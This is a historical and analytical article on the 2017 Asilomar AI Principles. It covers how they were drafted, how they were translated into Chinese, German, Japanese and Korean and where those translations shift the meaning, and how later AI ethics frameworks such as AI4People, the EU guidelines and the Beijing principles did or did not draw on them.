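# Translations and International Uptake of the Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 to 2019

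## What the Asilomar AI Principles say and how they were made

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements, most of them one sentence long, about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit, issued them in January 2017 after a conference at Asilomar, a meeting centre in Pacific Grove, California. Their subjects range from research funding and personal data to superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. The principles have no legal force. Supporters can sign them on FLI's website, and volunteers have translated them. The California Legislature declared its support for them in 2018.

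### The conference

Academics and technology entrepreneurs founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 to steer powerful new technologies towards good uses and away from large-scale disaster. According to its *2017 Making a Difference Annual Report*, FLI spent about $2 million that year, mostly on grants to 37 research teams, and campaigned against nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as working on AI. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT.

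FLI held an AI conference in Puerto Rico in 2015, which led to an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015). Thousands of people signed the letter, which called for more research on getting AI systems to do what people want. The Asilomar meeting, called Beneficial AI 2017, was the follow-up. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) describes a workshop for FLI's grant holders, then the main conference from the evening of 5 January to midday on 8 January. The sessions covered jobs and the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, superintelligence, and finally law and ethics.

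By FLI's count, 146 people attended. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Elon Musk. The organisers discouraged participants from reporting who said what, so the public record of the debate is limited mainly to FLI's account and a few people's general impressions.

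### How FLI drafted the list

According to *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the organisers began by reading existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiling a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then condensed this list into draft principles, looking for views that overlapped or could be combined into a single statement. Before the meeting in California, they surveyed the attendees, who suggested changes and additions, and FLI revised the draft heavily in response.

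At the conference, small breakout groups went through the revised draft. They improved some principles, added new ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle. FLI then asked all attendees how much they supported each version. The 23 principles on the final list each had support from at least 90% of participants. New Atlas' *Move over Asimov* and *Research Principles*, a lawyer's commentary from August 2017, both describe 90% support as a requirement for inclusion, which fits FLI's account. If all 146 attendees voted, a principle needed support from at least 132, but FLI's account includes neither turnout nor tallies for individual principles.

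The blogger Scott Alexander attended the conference and described the discussions of the draft principles in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He thought most of the draft was "generic platitudes" and found it funny to watch brilliant people argue over them at lunch. A Harvard philosophy professor moderated his table, explaining the moral idea behind each proposal and leading the group to what seemed in hindsight like the obvious answer. Friends at other tables told him that reactions ranged from eye-rolling to quarrels that nearly came to blows.

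The participants probably argued in earnest, but requiring 90% agreement from a group that included economists, philosophers, civil libertarians and technology executives probably still favoured wording that hardly anyone could refuse.

### The text

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has the 23 statements in three groups, each statement with a short title.

| Group | Numbers | Titles |
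|---|---|---|
| Research Issues | 1–5 | Research Goal; Research Funding; Science-Policy Link; Research Culture; Race Avoidance |
| Ethics and Values | 6–18 | Safety; Failure Transparency; Judicial Transparency; Responsibility; Value Alignment; Human Values; Personal Privacy; Liberty and Privacy; Shared Benefit; Shared Prosperity; Human Control; Non-subversion; AI Arms Race |
| Longer-term Issues | 19–23 | Capability Caution; Importance; Risks; Recursive Self-Improvement; Common Good |

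The Research Issues are addressed to people who do or fund AI research. Principle 1 gives the goal of that research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Research Principles*, written by a lawyer, calls this wording a double negative that only an engineer could love. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) points out that the contrast is weak, since something undirected can still do good and something tightly controlled can do harm. Under the more concrete Principle 5, on race avoidance, teams developing AI should cooperate so that none of them cuts corners on safety. At the conference, Alexander heard the reasoning behind this kind of rule, which is that two teams equally close to superintelligence will probably both skip the safety testing if the first to arrive gains a large advantage.

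Ethics and Values is the largest group, with 13 principles, and most of them apply to the kinds of AI system already in use in 2017. Under principle 8, when an autonomous system plays a part in a judicial decision, there should be an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. Alexander's notes give the example of a prisoner who asks why he was denied parole and is told that nobody knows and nobody can find out. Under principle 10, on value alignment, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Anca Dragan, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the principles, told FLI that she expects robots to optimise whatever people tell them to, rather than revolt, so people had better specify the right thing. Francesca Rossi of IBM, another signatory, wanted the principle to also cover systems that only advise a human who makes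 the final decision.

Under principle 19, the first of the Longer-term Issues, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because experts disagree. Principle 20 is that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth and should be given care and resources to match. Principle 21 calls for planning and mitigation of catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact". An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or its long-term potential. Principle 22 requires strict safety and control measures for AI systems that recursively self-improve, which means they use each improvement to improve themselves again and so gain ability very quickly. Under principle 23, people should develop superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals and for all of humanity, not for one state or organisation.

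Nearly all of the 23 principles use the word "should". Only three use the firmer "must": principle 13, against using personal data to curtail liberty unreasonably, and principles 21 and 22, on dangers that did not yet exist.

Researchers who supported a principle could still disagree about what it implied. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the list and agreed with principle 19 as written, but it bothered him because he thought it suggested that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He considered that a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville read the same principle as ordinary engineering prudence, and said AI safety researchers should assume the worst case, as cryptographers do.

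In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin of California Polytechnic State University raised a more technical worry about principle 21. The word "commensurate" could refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. If they are multiplied, a large enough catastrophe will dominate the calculation even when its probability is minute, and the result may mislead. Lin signed the principles anyway. Even when 90% of voters accept a sentence like this, its wording leaves room for them to favor quite different policies.

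### Why the last five mattered most to FLI

In the annual report for 2017, Tegmark wrote that FLI was concentrating on what would happen if artificial general intelligence, an AI that outperforms humans at all cognitive tasks, arrived within decades. He called this topic the most controversial and "ultimately most important". He did not single out principles 19–23 by number, but he praised the Asilomar text for having "real teeth" because it mentions recursive self-improvement, superintelligence and existential risk, whereas the 2015 letter was vague about keeping AI beneficial. Within the list, those three terms appear only in principles 21, 22 and 23. The 2015 letter contains none of them.

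Nobody can enforce the principles, and the organisers themselves called them "aspirational goals" in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). By "teeth", Tegmark seems to have meant that leading researchers had put their names to words that many in the field had avoided. According to Alexander's notes, one of the best-received talks was about breaking the taboo on AI safety research. The speaker told of a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Alexander thought the conference did a great job of making researchers believe that they all agreed on the value of this work, though he added that it was "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

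### Signatures and dates

The principles had more than 1,500 signatories by 31 January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). FLI's annual report gives 1,273 for the end of 2017, but it counts only AI researchers, so the two figures are not comparable. FLI's current page shows 5,720 signatures in all, including any added after 2019. The same page also has an older, undated count of 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. Any visitor can add a name, so the totals measure individual goodwill, not uptake by governments or companies.

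FLI's current page for the principles is dated 11 August 2017, but people were signing the text in January. FLI does not explain the gap, but its page for the 2015 open letter has a similar one. That page is dated 28 October 2015, although Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the letter on FLI's site on 11 January of that year. Most likely, both dates belong to the web pages and were added later. January 2017 is the better date for tracing who borrowed from whom, since a document from that spring could well have drawn on the principles.

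### An invited group writing for everyone

Asilomar was already famous for a similar meeting in February 1975, when about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, gathered there to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They had voluntarily paused some of the research while they assessed the dangers. A year later the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded, but no funder backed the 2017 principles in this way.

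Many scientists remember the 1975 Asilomar conference as a model of responsible self-regulation, but others remember that the people its rules would govern had set the agenda. Stilgoe (2023), in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation*, recalled Senator Ted Kennedy's complaint that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private". Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, judged the 2017 meeting more inclusive than the 1975 one, but thought it had repeated some of the same mistakes and produced "weak and speculative" principles.

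Blue and Hogan argue more harshly that FLI used the Asilomar format to promote longtermism, the belief that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority, and to keep the industry in control of AI policy. The public could watch the talks afterwards but had no say in the agenda or the text. They quote a warning from Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the 1975 effort, that self-regulation comes too late once corporate scientists dominate a field.

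Blue and Hogan's paper has two factual errors. It puts attendance at over 1,000, when the figure was 146, and it lists Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, among the absent, although FLI's caption to the conference photograph names her. The lower attendance helps their case because it shows a much smaller group, and the error about Whittaker hurts it only slightly, since the other five critics they name, including Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, are missing from the caption. Musk and Tallinn were among the sponsors, and executives from Google, DeepMind and Facebook spoke. Blue and Hogan overstate their case when they describe the conference as devoted to doomsday speculation, because whole sessions dealt with employment and law, and 18 of the 23 principles lie outside the Longer-term Issues section. They could have better supported their criticism that present harms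 were neglected by noting that the words "bias" and "discrimination" do not appear anywhere in the principles.

The participants' defence rests partly on who attended. In *Anca Dragan Interview* (Conn, 2017), Dragan said that a highlight was the mixture of industry and academia, and of computer science with economics, law and philosophy. This mixture answers a charge of technical narrowness, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the public. Alexander noted that most attendees were American or European and that the group lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

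Lin made a stronger case, describing the list as a "meta-analysis" of what groups such as the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, had already proposed, so that more people had shaped it than the guest list suggests. He also argued that scientists have a moral duty to speak up about what they build, because without them the products and their effects would not exist. That is a good argument for including scientists, and Blue and Hogan would not need to dispute it, since they object to the absence of other people. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a web page for public discussion of the principles, with an invitation to disagree politely, but only after the attendees had voted.

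## How volunteers translated the principles and what changed in the wording

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) relied on volunteers to translate its website. Its page for the principles links to translations on its own site in Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and Russian. FLI's annual reports name the people who organised the Japanese, Russian and Chinese work, but not the translators of the principles in any language.

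### The volunteers and their readers

Eric Gastfriend, who had been with the Future of Life Institute (FLI) since its founding, led a team of volunteers fluent in Japanese and English. According to FLI's *Making a Difference* (2017), they worked with two Japanese AI research groups, Dwango AI Lab and the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative. Through these groups, the team published a Japanese translation of FLI's research priorities, the document that accompanied the 2015 open letter, in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence. The journal probably reached Japanese researchers better than a page on a US nonprofit's website would have, but FLI does not report publishing a translation of the principles in a journal.

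Jacob Beebe, who joined in mid-2016, helped recruit and interview translators for the Russian pages and proofread their work. Na Li, also known as Lina, began volunteering in June 2016. She translated pages into Chinese and built a small team to translate more, as the Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes in *Making a Difference* (2018). A Chinese recruiting notice on the page for FLI's *Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI* (2016) lists Lina as the contact. It invites anyone interested in the safe development of technology to write, translate, promote FLI's work and talk to experts, and lists no requirement for experience in translation or AI. The 2018 report thanks eleven volunteers by name but does not give their tasks.

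By the end of 2017, FLI had translated 55 of its most popular pages into nine languages. By the end of 2018, Lina's team had contributed over 30 Chinese translations. Both totals cover the whole website, which also deals with nuclear weapons and biotechnology. The principles are only one page in each language.

FLI's visitor figures also cover the whole site. In 2017 the translations helped attract over a quarter of a million non-English speakers, and in 2018 about 250,000 people visited translated pages, out of well over a million visitors in total. The first figure counts people by language and the second by the pages they opened, so together they are a poor measure of growth. FLI gives no count for any translation of the principles. Its most popular page by far was a general introduction to the benefits and risks of AI, which had about three quarters of a million readers in 2018. Translations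 of that page may account for much of the foreign-language traffic.

### When each version appeared

| Language | Date the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Chinese | Possibly February or March 2017; June 2019 at the latest |
| German | Early 2018 at the latest |
| Japanese | June 2019 at the latest |
| Russian | June 2019 at the latest |
| Korean | Probably after June 2019; September 2024 at the latest |

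The dates on FLI's web pages are unreliable for the translations, as they are for the English text. The page with Lina's recruiting notice is dated January 2016, five months before she joined, so FLI must have added the notice later.

The early date for the Chinese translation depends on a count of signatures. CSDN's *人工智能的伦理和价值观* ("The ethics and values of AI"), a post on a Chinese site for programmers, introduces a Chinese text of the principles with the statement that more than 2,000 people had signed, including 844 experts in AI and robotics. That total is higher than the one for the end of January 2017. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, report that more than 1,000 AI scientists signed within the first six weeks, or by about mid-March. The figure of 844 was therefore probably current in February or early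 March. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the writer of the post may have copied an old number, and Bartosch and colleagues are not wholly reliable on figures. They put attendance at the conference at almost 1,000, several times the real number.

The evidence for a German translation is a footnote in Rehbein (2018), *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*. Writing in a German computing magazine, Rehbein quoted the principles in English and discussed how to translate one word. In the footnote, he wrote that a German translation, published "nachträglich" (afterwards), had used one of his options, but he did not name its publisher. He may have meant after the English original or after he had drafted the article, but either way the translation existed when the magazine's first issue of 2018 came out.

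The best evidence for the Japanese and Russian translations is an online reader's note of June 2019, *FLI's Asilomar AI Principles*, which lists translations into Chinese, German, Japanese and Russian. Translators for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) were certainly working earlier, since its *AI Open Letter Chinese* (2017) is dated 15 May and its *AI Open Letter Japanese* (2017) is dated 31 October. Both are versions of the 2015 open letter, and both link to German and Russian versions.

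The reader lists four languages in the same order as FLI's page does today, omitting only Korean. The list was probably copied from FLI's menu before Korean was added, although Korean could have been left out when the list was copied. The Korean version existed by 29 September 2024, when a lawyers' wiki that reproduces it was last edited.

### "Undirected" becomes "uncontrolled"

A Shanghai Jiao Tong University website has a bilingual text of the Future of Life Institute's principles, with each principle in English and then in Chinese. In principle 1, the Chinese for "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence" translates back as "intelligence that is beneficial (to humans) and not intelligence beyond (human) control". The translator used the brackets to mark words that are not in the English.

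An undirected intelligence is one that nobody has given a purpose, so the term is a criticism of researchers who pursue capability for its own sake, whereas an uncontrolled intelligence has escaped its makers. The Chinese version thus opens with a danger that appears much later in the English list, and it sharpens the contrast that Blue and Hogan found weak.

The Shanghai page doesn't name a translator or indicate that the Chinese text came from FLI. The CSDN post has the same Chinese headings and opening words, so the two sites probably copied a common source. That source could be FLI's Chinese page or an earlier translation that FLI may have adopted. The vocabulary differs from that of FLI's Chinese open letter, but this is weak evidence against FLI as the source when several volunteers shared the work. The text is best treated as a Chinese version in circulation whose translator is unknown.

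The Korean text has a clearer origin. 최's *아실로마 인공지능 원칙(2017.1)*, a lawyer's entry in a Korean legal wiki, presents it as the version on FLI's website. It translates "undirected" as "without direction" but, like the Chinese text, adds that humans are the ones who benefit. Rehbein had objected that principle 1 doesn't say who decides what is beneficial, or for whom. The Chinese and Korean translators both specified for whom, perhaps without noticing that the principle had left this open.

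### "Robust" and "value alignment"

In engineering, a robust system keeps working properly despite errors, attacks and unfamiliar conditions. Principle 2 uses the word in a question about how to stop future AI from malfunctioning or getting hacked. The Shanghai text has 健全 ("sound"), followed in brackets by the Chinese technical term 鲁棒性, which imitates the pronunciation of the English word. The Korean text has 강력하게 ("powerfully"), so the question becomes how to make AI powerful enough to do what people want.

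The Chinese version of FLI's open letter makes the same mistake, with more serious results. It translates "robust" as 强大 ("powerful") in its title and again in its conclusion, which calls research into making AI "powerful and beneficial" important and timely. It also uses 强大 where the English describes AI systems as increasingly "capable". The same word therefore refers to both the growing capability that worried the signatories and the robustness they proposed as a remedy.

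The Japanese letter uses the right word for "robust", 堅牢 ("sturdy"), but its central recommendation calls for robust and beneficial research instead of robust and beneficial AI systems. The Japanese and Chinese letters also both mistranslate "presidential panel", which refers to a panel set up by the president of a professional association for AI. In Japanese it becomes a head of state's panel, and in Chinese a panel of deans. An AI researcher checking the drafts would probably have caught these errors.

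"Value alignment" was still a specialist term in 2017, so the translators had to find or invent an equivalent. The Chinese title of principle 10 is 价值归属, roughly "value belonging", and the Chinese version of principle 2 likewise includes the question of which system of values AI should belong to. The Korean title, 가치관 정렬, is a literal "lining up of values". In both languages, the text under the title makes it clear enough that the system's goals and behaviour should agree with human values. The Korean leaves out the harder requirement, that designers be able to assure this. It also translates "status" as "attitude" in the question about AI's legal and ethical status, which changes a question about whether machines might have rights into one about how they should behave.

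### Rights, courts and power

The Shanghai text uses 权力 ("power") in place of 权利 ("rights") in principle 11, on human dignity, rights and freedoms, and again in principle 12, on people's right to control their data. Both words are pronounced *quánlì* and typed with the same keystrokes, so this is more likely a slip than a political choice.

Under Principle 13, the use of AI on personal data must not "unreasonably curtail" people's liberty. Rehbein complained that this permits any curtailment that counts as reasonable, and he offered three German words for "unreasonably": *unvernünftig* (irrational), *unangemessen* (inappropriate or disproportionate) and *übertrieben* (excessive). The published translation uses *unangemessen*, which is arguably the best choice for the principle's defenders because German courts ask whether a limit on a basic right is *angemessen*. The Korean wording, "unjustly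 reduce", is similarly firm. The Chinese wording forbids only "depriving" people of liberty "without reason", which would allow a great deal as long as there was some reason, so Rehbein's objection applies more strongly to it than to the English.

The translations also differ on who should check an AI system's explanation of its part in a court decision. The English version specifies "a competent human authority". The Korean translator seems to have read "human" as "human rights" and translated the phrase as an authoritative human rights body. The Chinese version requires experts in the relevant field to find the explanation acceptable, which is less demanding than an audit.

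The change to Principle 17 in the Chinese translation is less obvious. In the English version, people who gain power by controlling highly advanced AI should respect the "social and civic processes" on which society depends. The Chinese version is instead about the power people grant to the AI, so it restricts the AI rather than the people who control it. It also replaces "processes" with "order", which is a more conservative thing to protect, since "processes" could include elections and protest.

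### The Longer-term Issues

The Chinese version of principle 19, on the upper limits of AI, nearly reverses its meaning. The English gives the lack of consensus as the reason for caution, and warns equally against overestimating AI and assuming that progress will soon stop. The Chinese warns only against assumptions that are "too high", then adds that no consensus exists on this point. This makes the principle itself seem disputed, although it had passed the vote at Asilomar. The Korean translator rendered the sentence accurately.

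The Chinese translation of principle 21 calls for targeted planning and for efforts to reduce "foreseeable" impact, which removes the ambiguity Patrick Lin found in "commensurate". The new wording is easier to follow, but it weakens a principle about catastrophes that nobody has seen before.

"Superintelligence" was fairly easy to translate. Chinese has 超级智能 and Korean 초지능, both built from "super" and "intelligence". But both translations of principle 23 leave out the word "only". In the English, superintelligence "should only be developed" in the service of widely shared ideals and for all humanity. In the Korean, it "should be developed" for those purposes, which a reader could take as encouragement to build it. The Chinese also drops "should" and describes what the development of superintelligence is for. Principle 23 is the last in the part of the list Tegmark was proudest of, and neither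 translation makes it a clear condition on building the technology.

### Other translations and their use

At least one person started an independent translation. *Asilomar AI Alapelvek* ("Asilomar AI Principles"), an unsigned Hungarian note made from FLI's English page, condenses principles 1 to 9 and leaves the other 14, beginning with value alignment, in English. It reduces principle 1 to the statement that AI research must be useful, omitting the contrast between undirected and beneficial intelligence. There is no sign that anyone used the translation.

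There is also little evidence that anyone used the hosted translations. The Korean lawyer copied one into a reference work, but may have done so years after 2019. Rehbein and his colleagues at the Federation of German Scientists, who published the longest German critique of the principles, cited FLI's English page in June 2018, when a German version already existed. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also linked to the English page in a table comparing AI ethics documents, although it gave both Japanese and English links for some of the other documents.

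Signatures on the 2015 letter don't show how widely the Chinese translation was used, because Chinese readers had to sign on the English page. The mistranslations may be better evidence. A Chinese policy document that called for "value belonging", or used the Chinese wording of principle 1 to warn against intelligence beyond human control, would probably have drawn on the translation, whereas a general call for safe and beneficial AI could have come from many other sources.

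## Where later AI ethics documents cite the principles

Many of the AI ethics documents that governments, companies and research groups published after January 2017 overlap with the Asilomar AI Principles. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its principles as among the "earliest and most influential" in AI governance. They were certainly early, but their influence is harder to establish, because a later document can mention them without using them. A listing is a mention in a table, bibliography or survey that doesn't say the document drew on the principles. In attributed use, a document names the principles as a source for its own content. A resemblance is similar content with no mention of the principles. Listings are fairly common. Attributed use is rare, and the clearest example is AI4People, a European framework from 2018.

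### Why similar wording proves little

FLI compiled its first draft from existing documents, so some phrases in the principles are older than the principles. Under principle 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The Partnership on AI, a group whose members include Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, had used the same eight words in its tenets of September 2016. The Partnership also wanted a culture of "cooperation, trust, and openness" among AI scientists, which is close to the wording of principle 4, "cooperation, trust, and transparency". Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes both texts in its *AIガイドライン比較表* ("AI guideline comparison table"), where the overlap is easy to see. Later writers who used the first phrase could have found it in either list.

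The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence could not have copied its ethical guidelines from FLI's published list, although it released them on 28 February 2017, a month after FLI issued the principles. The society's ethics committee wrote its first draft in the first half of 2016, discussed it in public that June and finished revising it in December (Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, 2017). The first article of the guidelines commits members to protecting human rights and dignity and respecting cultural diversity, and Asilomar principle 11 combines dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity in much the same way. Both groups were probably using the ordinary language of human rights.

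### Japan and the United Kingdom

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence held an open debate at its annual conference on 24 May 2017, and about half the audience came from outside the society. According to its account of the debate, *公開討論：人工知能学会 倫理委員会* (2017), Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo introduced the Asilomar principles, and Richard Mallah of FLI presented them in a video message. The panel then discussed the society's own guidelines and *Ethically Aligned Design*, a long report from the IEEE. It agreed to keep working with the IEEE, perhaps partly because an IEEE representative was present.

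An August 2019 table by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists the Asilomar principles in unusual detail. It compares nine documents, three of them from the Japanese government, under headings such as privacy, safety and human dignity. An earlier draft already had a column for Asilomar. In the final version, officials sorted 19 of the 23 principles into the rows and left out numbers 1, 2, 19 and 21.

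The officials' sorting changed the emphasis of the Longer-term Issues. Principle 23, on superintelligence, is in the row for diversity and inclusion, next to the two principles on sharing AI's benefits. Principle 20, that advanced AI could change the history of life on Earth, is under sustainability, alongside European text about the environment. Principle 22, on self-improving systems, is under safety, where it fits well. Principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, is missing. The table has no row for such risks, probably because the officials built it around the subjects of their own guidelines. The Asilomar column is empty in the row for fairness and discrimination.

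The same ministry had published draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, six months after Asilomar. Under one of the nine principles, controllability, developers should test systems in advance, experiment in closed environments and arrange supervision by humans or other trustworthy AI systems. This advice is more practical than anything in the Asilomar text. Both lists include safety, privacy and transparency, but so do most lists of this kind. None of the ministry's nine principles is about superintelligence or catastrophe.

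In Britain, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence proposed a national AI code in *AI in the UK*, a report that UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018) announced on 16 April 2018. Before proposing the code, the committee reviewed existing initiatives, but did not include the Asilomar principles. It described the principles of IBM and the accounting software company Sage, DeepMind's ethics unit, the Partnership on AI, the IEEE's manual, a British robotics standard and ten principles that the innovation charity Nesta had drafted only two months earlier.

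The omission is informative because readers would most expect to find the principles here. Most of the review rests on evidence that companies and organisations gave to the inquiry, so groups that wrote to the committee were more likely to appear in it. The omission therefore doesn't show that the committee had rejected the principles or had never heard of them. The first principle of the resulting code, on developing AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity, resembles Asilomar principle 23, but these phrases are so common that the resemblance is very weak evidence that the committee drew on it.

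### AI4People and the European Union

AI4People was a project of Atomium, a European institute for science, media and democracy. Its scientific committee, under the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, wanted to give Europe practical recommendations without writing another list of principles from scratch. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) therefore merged six existing lists, naming the Asilomar AI Principles first. The others are the Montreal Declaration, the IEEE's general principles, the House of Lords code, the Partnership on AI's tenets and the ethical principles that the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies set out in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018).

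The paper leaves out Asilomar's five Research Issues as too specific to the practicalities of AI development, and most of the Partnership's tenets for similar reasons. Of the 47 principles that remain, 18 come from Asilomar, more than from any other list. The paper sorts the 47 under the four traditional headings of medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. It then adds a fifth heading, explicability, which covers both how an AI system works and who is responsible for it.

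Much of Asilomar's middle group fits this scheme easily. Human control of decisions belongs under autonomy, shared benefit and prosperity under justice, and transparency under explicability. The long-term principles fit badly:

- Principle 19 warns against strong assumptions about how capable AI can become. Floridi and colleagues cite it as a warning about misuse, which turns a point about uncertainty into a point about harm.
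- Principle 21, on catastrophic and existential risks, does not appear in their discussion.
- Principle 22, on recursive self-improvement, gets a brief mention under non-maleficence.
- Principle 23 contributes only its title, "Common Good", which they use as evidence that Asilomar supports beneficence in general. They leave out its subject, superintelligence, and the condition it places on building it.

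Principle 5, under which teams racing to develop AI should not cut corners on safety, was dropped with the rest of the Research Issues, although it is as much about avoiding harm as any principle that was kept. Floridi and colleagues argue that their five headings capture the meaning of all 47 principles. This is true only in the sense that preventing human extinction is a way of avoiding harm. Their 20 recommendations include an AI ombudsperson, a European oversight agency and insurance for AI harms, but none of them covers superintelligence.

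They are also too impressed by the agreement among their sources, which they find "reassuring". They quote the same words, about benefiting and empowering as many people as possible, from the Partnership under beneficence and from Asilomar under justice. The Partnership published them first, so Asilomar seems to have reused its wording rather than reached the same view independently.

The next document in the chain is the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which the European Commission's expert group on AI issued in December, about three weeks after the AI4People paper came out. The group received more than 500 comments and presented the final version on 8 April 2019, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). *Towards a responsible innovation*, a report by the United Nations and Interpol, lists the final version's four ethical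 principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability.

The European Commission's expert group very probably took the four principles in its guidelines from AI4People. They match all of AI4People's five headings except beneficence. Three of the four could have come straight from medical ethics, but explicability could not, because Floridi and colleagues had presented it as their own addition. Another possible source was the European Group on Ethics' statement. A notice on WiredGov records that the Commission announced in March 2018 that the guidelines would build on that statement, but the group called the idea "accountability". Floridi and three of his co-authors, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi, also sat on the Commission's expert group.

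It is much less clear whether anything distinctive to Asilomar reached the guidelines. All six of AI4People's sources included the idea that people should be able to understand AI decisions and hold them to account, so AI4People did not need Asilomar for its explicability principle. AI4People had largely dropped the content found only or mainly in Asilomar when it merged its sources. The guidelines do include a hope that AI will benefit future generations, but it appears under a requirement about society and the environment, and concern for future generations is a standard part of environmental policy. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, was also a member of the expert group, so FLI's ideas could have reached the group without any document.

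The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019. The five principles for developers and users cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. They overlap with the Ethics and Values section of the Asilomar principles about as much as the EU guidelines do, and none concerns superintelligence.

### The Beijing AI Principles

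The Beijing AI Principles resemble the Longer-term Issues more closely than any other later document does, though they do not mention Asilomar. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led their release on 25 May 2019, and Tsinghua University, Peking University and several national research institutes endorsed them the same day. The English text, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, ends with a clause on long-term planning. It encourages people to keep studying the potential dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence", and to consider "strategic designs" that would keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

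| Asilomar principle | Nearest content in the Beijing text |
|---|---|
| 19. Avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI | None |
| 20. Plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance | Strategic designs for the long term |
| 21. Plan for and reduce catastrophic and existential risks | Research on potential risks, with no mention of catastrophe |
| 22. Strict control of self-improving AI | A general duty to make AI systems controllable |
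| 23. Superintelligence only for shared ideals and all humanity | AI should always benefit society and nature |

The texts share a subject, but the only wording they share is "superintelligence" and a few general terms such as "beneficial". The Beijing clause is also milder. It encourages research, whereas principles 21 and 22 set requirements for dealing with the danger. It places no condition on building superintelligence.

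Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, had studied the Asilomar text closely, which is better evidence of a connection than the wording. Five months before the Beijing release, Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) compared 27 sets of AI principles in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles*. They put Asilomar first in their list and returned to it several times. They praised it for separating two reasons for transparency that other groups tended to mix up: finding out why a system failed and explaining a court decision. They also found that most of the 27 sets had nothing on AGI or superintelligence, and recommended long-term planning for both.

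Zeng then led the drafting of a document with a clause called "Long-term Planning" that names both. It is reasonable to think that Asilomar helped bring the subject to his attention, but it was not his only possible source. The same sample included OpenAI's charter, which is about AGI throughout, and a set of "harmonious" AI principles hosted by his own institute. The Beijing text's language of harmony and symbiosis is closer to the institute's interest in harmony than to anything FLI wrote.

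Zeng's convictions may explain the clause just as well. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from a US research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes his later warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. That speech doesn't establish what he thought in 2019, but it does make it less likely that he added superintelligence merely to match a foreign list. He and his colleagues cited FLI's English page, so the oddities of the Chinese translation don't help trace what he read.

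A Chinese government expert committee published eight principles on 17 June 2019, just over three weeks after the Beijing text. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the committee calls for avoiding "data and platform monopolies", where the Beijing text has "data/platform monopolies". Both documents end with a hope that AI will always be good for society. These parallels are much closer than any between Beijing and Asilomar. The committee wrote only of future risks from "increasingly advanced AI" and did not mention Asilomar or superintelligence. A national document in China therefore included the long-term concern, but in terms that could refer to almost any future system.

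### Companies

A company's employees can sign the principles without committing the company. IBM researcher Francesca Rossi signed, for example, but IBM published its own principles in January 2017. Zeng and colleagues quote IBM's view that cognitive systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency", which directly conflicts with principle 19's advice against strong assumptions about the limits of AI.

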